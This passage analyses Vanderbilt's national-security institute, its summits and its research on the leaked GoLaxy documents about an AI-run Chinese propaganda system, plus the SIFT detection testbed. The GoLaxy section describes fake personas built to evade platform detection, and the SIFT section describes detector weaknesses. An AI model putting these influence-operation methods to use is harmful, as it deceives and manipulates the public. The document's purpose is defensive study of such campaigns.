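OpenAI said it appointed Nakasone because his cybersecurity experience would help the company protect its systems. The best-known objection came from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013. He called the appointment a betrayal of the public's rights and told people not to trust OpenAI. The worry is understandable, because users tell chatbots a great deal about themselves and Nakasone had run an agency that collects private communications. But the records of those chats also make OpenAI a target for foreign spies, and few people know more than Nakasone about stopping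 them.

Nakasone also joined the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. When Altman left that committee in September 2024, Nakasone told The Record that this was "a normal progression" for a growing company. He said that before OpenAI released o1, a model designed to reason through problems, the members had done a lot of work asking how safe it was and how sure they could be. Altman's departure arguably made the committee more independent, since a chief executive should not review the safety of his own company's products.

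In its main account of the 2025 summit, Vanderbilt identified Nakasone as the institute's founding director but did not mention his seat on OpenAI's board, and neither did the programme. Nakasone had discussed the seat with reporters on the day the institute opened. Still, he and Altman talked on stage about why people from national security should help shape AI, and his seat was a prime example. The institute should have told its readers about it, because it promotes itself as neutral ground.

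### The 2026 summit

A year later the summit had grown too large for the campus. The Vanderbilt Hustler reported that more than 1,000 people attended on 23 and 24 April 2026 at The Pinnacle, a music venue in downtown Nashville. That was over three times the estimated attendance in 2023. The theme was asymmetry, the ability of small or weak forces to do great damage to strong ones, often with cheap technology.

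General Caine gave the opening keynote less than two months after the attacks on Iran began. He urged leaders to ask "and then what?" before using force, since wars go wrong when nobody has decided what should follow the first strike. He also wanted the armed forces to adopt AI early and make it part of daily work. He argued that the usual 10 to 15 years for developing military technology was too slow, according to Vanderbilt University's *Inside Vanderbilt’s Asness Summit* (2026).

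Michael Kurilla, a retired general who had commanded US forces in the Middle East, said the country was in "a race for relevance" and that success now depended on using AI to process data faster than the enemy. This is hard to reconcile with the previous year's calls for human judgement, because the faster a force acts on its machines' recommendations, the less time anyone has to ask Caine's question.

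Ukraine provided the main example of asymmetry. Small Wars Journal reported from a panel on supply chains that the country was on course to build seven million drones in 2026. Because designs change quickly, stockpiles soon become obsolete, and an army needs factories that can increase production during a war. Members of a later panel added that it needs enough trained operators, and that the Pentagon's purchasing rules date from an era when weapons took decades to build.

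Other speakers discussed economic and cyber policy. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, wanted the government to take more considered risks in industrial policy and to help workers and communities adapt to AI. Timothy Haugh, by then retired, argued for constant pressure on China in cyberspace to change its behaviour, instead of relying on threats to deter attacks.

Haugh also advised students to learn to code, use AI models and understand what the models do badly. He pointed to a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin where students gain experience by doing cybersecurity work at low cost. Vanderbilt could learn from that arrangement, because students get real work without having to wait for a federal agency to offer them a place.

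Nakasone and Diermeier now compare the summit with the World Economic Forum in Davos and the Munich Security Conference. Nakasone called Nashville the "third leg of a stool", where universities would challenge the assumptions of the other two. The comparison is premature for a five-year-old meeting, even a fast-growing one. Two Georgetown graduate students writing in Small Wars Journal were impressed by the summit but admitted that its arguments were already familiar in Washington. They attributed its novelty to the mix of people, with students sitting beside four-star generals and engineers beside former cabinet members.

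The institute also holds smaller events during the rest of the year. Stanley McChrystal, a former commander in Afghanistan, spoke in September 2025, and Richard Moore, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke in February 2026. The institute says it also became a partner in November 2025 in a long-running symposium organised by alumni of Vanderbilt's naval officer training programme.

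### The Washington event and the drone contest

At the 2025 summit, the university promised a new meeting for policymakers in Washington that October, called "Convening in the Capital". The institute later advertised its "inaugural" Convening in the Capital for 18 November 2026, so the first meeting was evidently postponed by 13 months. The institute does not seem to have explained the delay.

The event planned for 2025 was a general discussion of national security among policymakers. After the delay, the 2026 meeting had a narrower subject, the use of drones and other autonomous systems in large numbers. The institute's *Convene* lists Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as the main speaker, and also lists Oleksandr Kamyshin, Ukraine's former minister for strategic industries. The 2026 plan also included live technology demonstrations. The institute has apparently not published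 an account of what the speakers said.

On the same day, the institute launched a contest, the Autonomous Warfare Challenge, and released the military scenario on which it is based. Undergraduate teams from anywhere in the country can enter, which makes it the institute's first prominent student programme aimed well beyond Vanderbilt. Teams must work out how soldiers, drones and autonomous systems could carry out a complex mission together. According to the institute, the prizes total $20,000, and teams will compete for the chance to defend their strategies before experts at the 2027 summit. In its short notice, the institute doesn't specify which decisions a human must make, so the judges will have to decide how much weight to give that question.

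## Research on AI propaganda: the GoLaxy documents and SIFT

The institute's best-known research came from its Wicked Problems Lab, part of the "innovate" pillar. Brett Goldstein, who leads the lab, is a computer scientist and a former head of the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Pentagon. According to the institute, the lab develops cybersecurity tools to protect critical infrastructure such as energy and water services, works on the safe use of AI models in national security, and, in strategic intelligence, looks for new ways to understand world events through data.

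The lab's first papers covered topics outside that list. In April 2025 it called for stronger "red teams", groups that look for flaws in their own side's plans, and in June it proposed rethinking American nuclear deterrence, according to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Wicked-Problems-Lab*. But the lab owes its reputation to a leak from the Chinese company GoLaxy.

### How the documents became public

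Goldstein was at a conference in April 2025 when a trusted colleague sent him a link, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. After checking it for malware, he found files in Mandarin, with technical diagrams and photographs of prominent Americans. That night he pasted passages into a large language model to find out what they were about. He then turned to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and had lived in Taiwan. Benson said he was "very skeptical" at first and asked for more time with the files.

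Goldstein later told reporters that the sender was a security researcher, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*. The original leaker seems to have been a GoLaxy employee angry about pay and working conditions, as The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports. Nobody has publicly named either person or explained how the files passed between them. The lab has also confused the date of the discovery with the date of its announcement, August 2025, in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026).

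They made the announcement in a guest essay for The New York Times, which The Salt Lake Tribune also ran as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*. They argued that propaganda that slips unnoticed into ordinary online conversation had replaced the flood of falsehoods as the main danger. They wanted the Defense Department to target foreign influence networks, the FBI to help social media companies remove fake personas, and the private sector to get better at detecting AI-made content. The Trump administration, however, had already dismantled the teams at the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency that warned the public about foreign campaigns.

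The same month, Goldstein and Nakasone briefed reporters at DEF CON. Nakasone said that adversaries could now produce and deliver propaganda at an unprecedented speed and scale. He recommended "persistent engagement", his approach at Cyber Command, which meant constantly confronting adversaries in their own networks. Goldstein doubted that regulation would help and preferred private investment in detection and more academic research of the kind his own lab does.

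Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that it could not verify the documents because Vanderbilt had not released them. On 8 September 2025 the institute announced that it was publishing nearly 400 pages that morning (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, 2025). It explained on the archive's home page, Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, that it wanted journalists, policymakers and the public to examine the evidence directly. Releasing the files was the most useful thing the institute did in the affair, because researchers in Taiwan and Europe have since used them to reach more cautious conclusions than Vanderbilt's.

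The project is also the closest the institute has come to the "surge" on a chosen problem that Nakasone promised in 2024, although it began with a chance tip and two researchers.

### What the system is supposed to do

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that analyses public opinion for businesses and the Chinese government. In the documents, it promotes the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, a product meant to run an influence operation from start to finish.

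According to the documents, GoLaxy's system first collects tens of millions of pieces of data from the Chinese platform Weibo, 1.8 million articles a day from WeChat, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. Software then sorts this material by topic and sentiment so that operators can see which arguments are spreading and who is making them.

It then picks out people worth influencing and profiles each one's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and weak points. For Hong Kong, the company claimed to have filtered 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key participants and just over 100 opinion leaders. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* reports these figures from an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei.

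AI tools then draft messages and rewrite them in several styles to suit different audiences. One project called for at least 100 invented personas who could converse in Mandarin, English and Hoklo (often called Taiwanese) across ten scripted situations. Operators would use a central dashboard to direct hundreds of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms to post, comment and share.

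To avoid detection, each persona posts from one device, with a stable internet address and regular hours in a single time zone. The system is also supposed to collect people's replies and adjust the tone and content of what it sends them. GoLaxy promised a message for each individual. Goldstein stressed that this differed from his own earlier work, in which 10 or 20 variables, such as region, race and income, were enough to define a whole group of voters.

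### The Americans in the files

Goldstein and Benson reported that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The New York Times reported that it also had profiles of 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters, along with journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs. All the representatives listed in the documents were Republicans, but the newspaper said GoLaxy had probably collected data on Democrats too.

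Doublethink Lab interpreted the same archive differently, describing a dashboard for American elections with data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting members. Because the number 117 appears in both accounts, one team may have misread the Chinese, but the files may also describe two separate collections.

The documents do not show how detailed GoLaxy's profiles of Americans were or what the company did with them. A profile could be anything from a psychological study to a copy of a public biography. GoLaxy told the Times that its products relied mainly on open-source data and that it did not specially collect data targeting US officials.

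### How far the evidence goes

There is better evidence that the documents are authentic than that GoLaxy had the abilities it advertised. The evidence that it used those abilities is weaker still, and the evidence that it changed anyone's mind is the weakest.

The documents are probably genuine. Former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. When the newspaper asked GoLaxy for comment, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. Goldstein watched a whole section on government relationships disappear. The deleted material matched the files, though a company might remove such material only to limit bad publicity.

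Doublethink Lab also found support for the documents outside the archive. It identified four social media accounts that it was confident GoLaxy ran, partly because company engineers named and pictured in the documents had followed or befriended two of them. GoLaxy called the newspaper's information "misinformation" and denied the activities described, but its denial does not show that anyone forged the files. How the files got from the leaker to the lab remains unknown, so someone could have removed or altered pages along the way.

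Even if the documents are genuine, they may contain exaggerations, because some were sales pitches. Doublethink Lab thought the GoPro presentation was for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom GoLaxy had good reason to impress.

GoLaxy's ability to collect data is easy to believe. It was marketing a system for monitoring public opinion as early as 2009, according to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank. Doublethink Lab counted 170 detailed profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. Those records came from closed databases, so GoLaxy's reference to open-source data was at best incomplete.

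There is less evidence for personas that hold convincing conversations. Goldstein and Benson acknowledged that the documents contained no examples of such exchanges. GoLaxy admitted that it struggled to create large numbers of believable accounts without the platforms noticing. Ohlberg found that the company had particular trouble on Facebook and was short of money. Ohlberg also judged that fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing in 2026, and that most Chinese firms in the business relied on human operators assisted by software. Goldstein and Benson's description of AI propaganda as "operational" and "sophisticated" fits GoLaxy's ambitions better than its demonstrated abilities.

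The dates are another reason for caution. Most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Axios reported that GoLaxy had created personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model and had allegedly used them in Hong Kong and Taiwan. But DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after Taiwan's election and more than four years after the Hong Kong campaign. GoLaxy may have used older AI, but it could not have used that model in either campaign.

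The company seems to have run influence operations of some kind. According to the documents, it identified opponents of the 2020 national security law in Hong Kong, which cracked down on dissent, and used fake profiles to "correct" what it considered lies. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's policies. These accounts of its work are specific, but they come from the company itself, which wanted credit for it.

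The evidence on Taiwan's January 2024 election mostly concerns GoLaxy's preparations. In one weekly report, GoLaxy tracked 634,448 items of online content and analysed the candidates' arguments. In December 2023 it recommended messages that could exploit divisions among voters and weaken the governing Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes China's claims to the island. Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company also recommended using bot networks. The Times could not tell from the documents whether GoPro had automatically produced or distributed any propaganda.

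Later accounts often dropped that uncertainty. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* said that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in both places. In September 2025 a Taiwanese official cited Vanderbilt's research and said the results of GoLaxy's work had already appeared in election disinformation and deepfakes, according to Taipei Times (2025). In January 2026 an editorial in Taipei Times (2026) presented the use of AI-generated bots in the election as fact. The official may have had access to secret intelligence, but neither Taipei Times article gives new evidence that would settle the question.

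Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, according to the Taipei Times. But that total covers China's activity as a whole, and Doublethink Lab could confidently connect only four accounts to GoLaxy. Ohlberg wrote that the accounts found through the files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be part of sophisticated campaigns.

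The Times reported that GoLaxy had not mounted a campaign in the United States, and former officials said the government had seen no evidence of one. Goldstein and Benson agreed that GoLaxy's active operations appeared limited to Asia, but thought it was preparing to expand.

There is little evidence that GoLaxy changed public opinion. The company boasted of "certain political effects" but gave no way to check them. Its pandemic campaign seems to have made little difference, since public opposition eventually forced Beijing to abandon the policy. In Taiwan, the Democratic Progressive Party kept the presidency but came out weaker, and former officials and experts disagreed about whether China's effort had contributed. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations and considers GoLaxy very important, told the Times that there were "not a lot of good examples of success" in the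 field.

Evidence from other Chinese campaigns also suggests modest effects. In June 2026 OpenAI described Chinese efforts to use ChatGPT to stir up opposition to American tariffs and data centres, and said they seemed to have had little or no effect (Reuters, *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent*, 2026). More effective campaigns may have gone undetected. US intelligence officials said they did not assess how well foreign operations worked in 2024 because that would have required searching through Americans' social media posts.

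### GoLaxy and the Chinese state

GoLaxy told the Times that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise", but corporate records contradict this. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) found that government entities beneficially owned almost a third of the company. GoLaxy's largest shareholder was Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker on a US blacklist, and the two companies had shared executives. A research institute of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy and still held a fifth of its shares.

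According to Doublethink Lab, GoLaxy's clients included China's internet regulator, the government office responsible for Taiwan and a military unit that oversees psychological operations against the island. These clients make it hard to believe that GoLaxy was meaningfully independent of the state, but they don't show that officials approved each campaign. Goldstein and Benson wrote that nobody had publicly confirmed formal government control. US officials told the Times that Beijing might not direct the firm's daily work, but they had little doubt that it endorsed the operations.

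Ohlberg argues that GoLaxy is an ordinary firm in a large industry. Since 2016 the Chinese government has required its offices at every level to respond quickly to public criticism, and thousands of them buy monitoring services from competing firms. Many of these firms also supply software for managing paid or volunteer commenters, and some now offer the same services on Western platforms. If Ohlberg is right, sanctions on GoLaxy alone would achieve little. But firms that developed their methods in China, where the government can censor opponents, may find foreign audiences much harder to manage.

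### The reporter who was also a fellow

Julian Barnes (2025) wrote the Times news report on GoLaxy less than five months after becoming a fellow of the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security. The institute had said that fellows would, among other things, "raise awareness of the work of our Institute".

The article calls the institute "a nonpartisan research and educational center". The copy in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, does not mention the fellowship. It also omits the byline, so the newspaper may have disclosed the connection in a note beside the byline. A disclosure in the article itself would have been better, because readers had good reason to treat the report as an independent check on the essay.

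The reporting appears to have been independent. Barnes found officials who could confirm parts of the story, included GoLaxy's denials and was more careful than Goldstein and Benson about what the system had achieved. The institute still benefited from the coverage, and cited its appearance in the Times when it announced its next large grant.

### A second leak

In September 2025, a large online leak from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system, gave the lab another set of Chinese documents to study. Benson and Goldstein reported in May 2026 that Geedge was exploring how to combine data on people's browsing, movements and social ties into profiles that would predict who might cause trouble. The company had also exported its technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

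They used the leak to argue for stricter American controls on exports of advanced chips. In documents from 2024, Geedge's researchers complained of limited computing power and then turned to simpler methods, at a time when US restrictions had made chips scarce. This is reasonable evidence that the shortage slowed one company. They also noted that demand within China was rising fast, so it is less clear how much of the shortage the controls caused. They were more careful here than in the GoLaxy essay, and said plainly that the system's real abilities remained unclear.

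### SIFT

The Hewlett Foundation supported the Geedge paper, but the main purpose of its $2.5 million grant is to build the Synthetic Information Filtering Testbed, or SIFT. The grant runs from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2027. Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Vanderbilt University Institute of National Security Awarded $2.5 Million Grant* (2026) describes a secure research platform with three functions:

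- generating messages with AI to simulate a hostile influence campaign
- detecting those messages among genuine online conversations
- finding the patterns and networks that reveal a coordinated operation

A simulated testbed lets researchers count both the propaganda accounts a detector misses and its false alarms, because they planted the propaganda themselves. Misses are hard to count on a real platform, where nobody can be sure which accounts belong to a campaign.

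The institute promises to release SIFT to people working against influence operations by the end of the grant. It has apparently published no results so far. In September 2026, almost halfway through the grant, the only item it had listed under *Project Sift* was the funding announcement. A two-year project can reasonably spend its first year building the tool, but the institute has published no milestones for judging its progress.

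A similar project, *TeleTwin* (2026), shows how hard the task will be. It simulates the messaging service Telegram, with AI agents running ordinary channels and researchers adding propaganda campaigns. None of the detectors tested could separate the campaign channels from the ordinary ones. One detector looks for channels that post similar content. When its threshold was low enough to catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, it also flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 ordinary ones.

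This happened partly because the same AI model wrote for all the ordinary channels, so they reacted to the same news in much the same words and already looked like a coordinated campaign. SIFT could avoid this by using real people's posts, as the institute's description suggests it will. But many people now write with AI, so a detector that recognises machine-made text will also flag users who have nothing to do with propaganda.

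*TeleTwin* also found that some of the ordinary channels repeated the campaign's arguments in their own posts, and that detectors then mistook several of these channels for part of the campaign. On a real platform, the same mistake would mean accusing people of working for a foreign government because its propaganda had persuaded them. Doublethink Lab's identification of the GoLaxy accounts suggests another approach, since one of its best clues was who had befriended the accounts rather than how they wrote.
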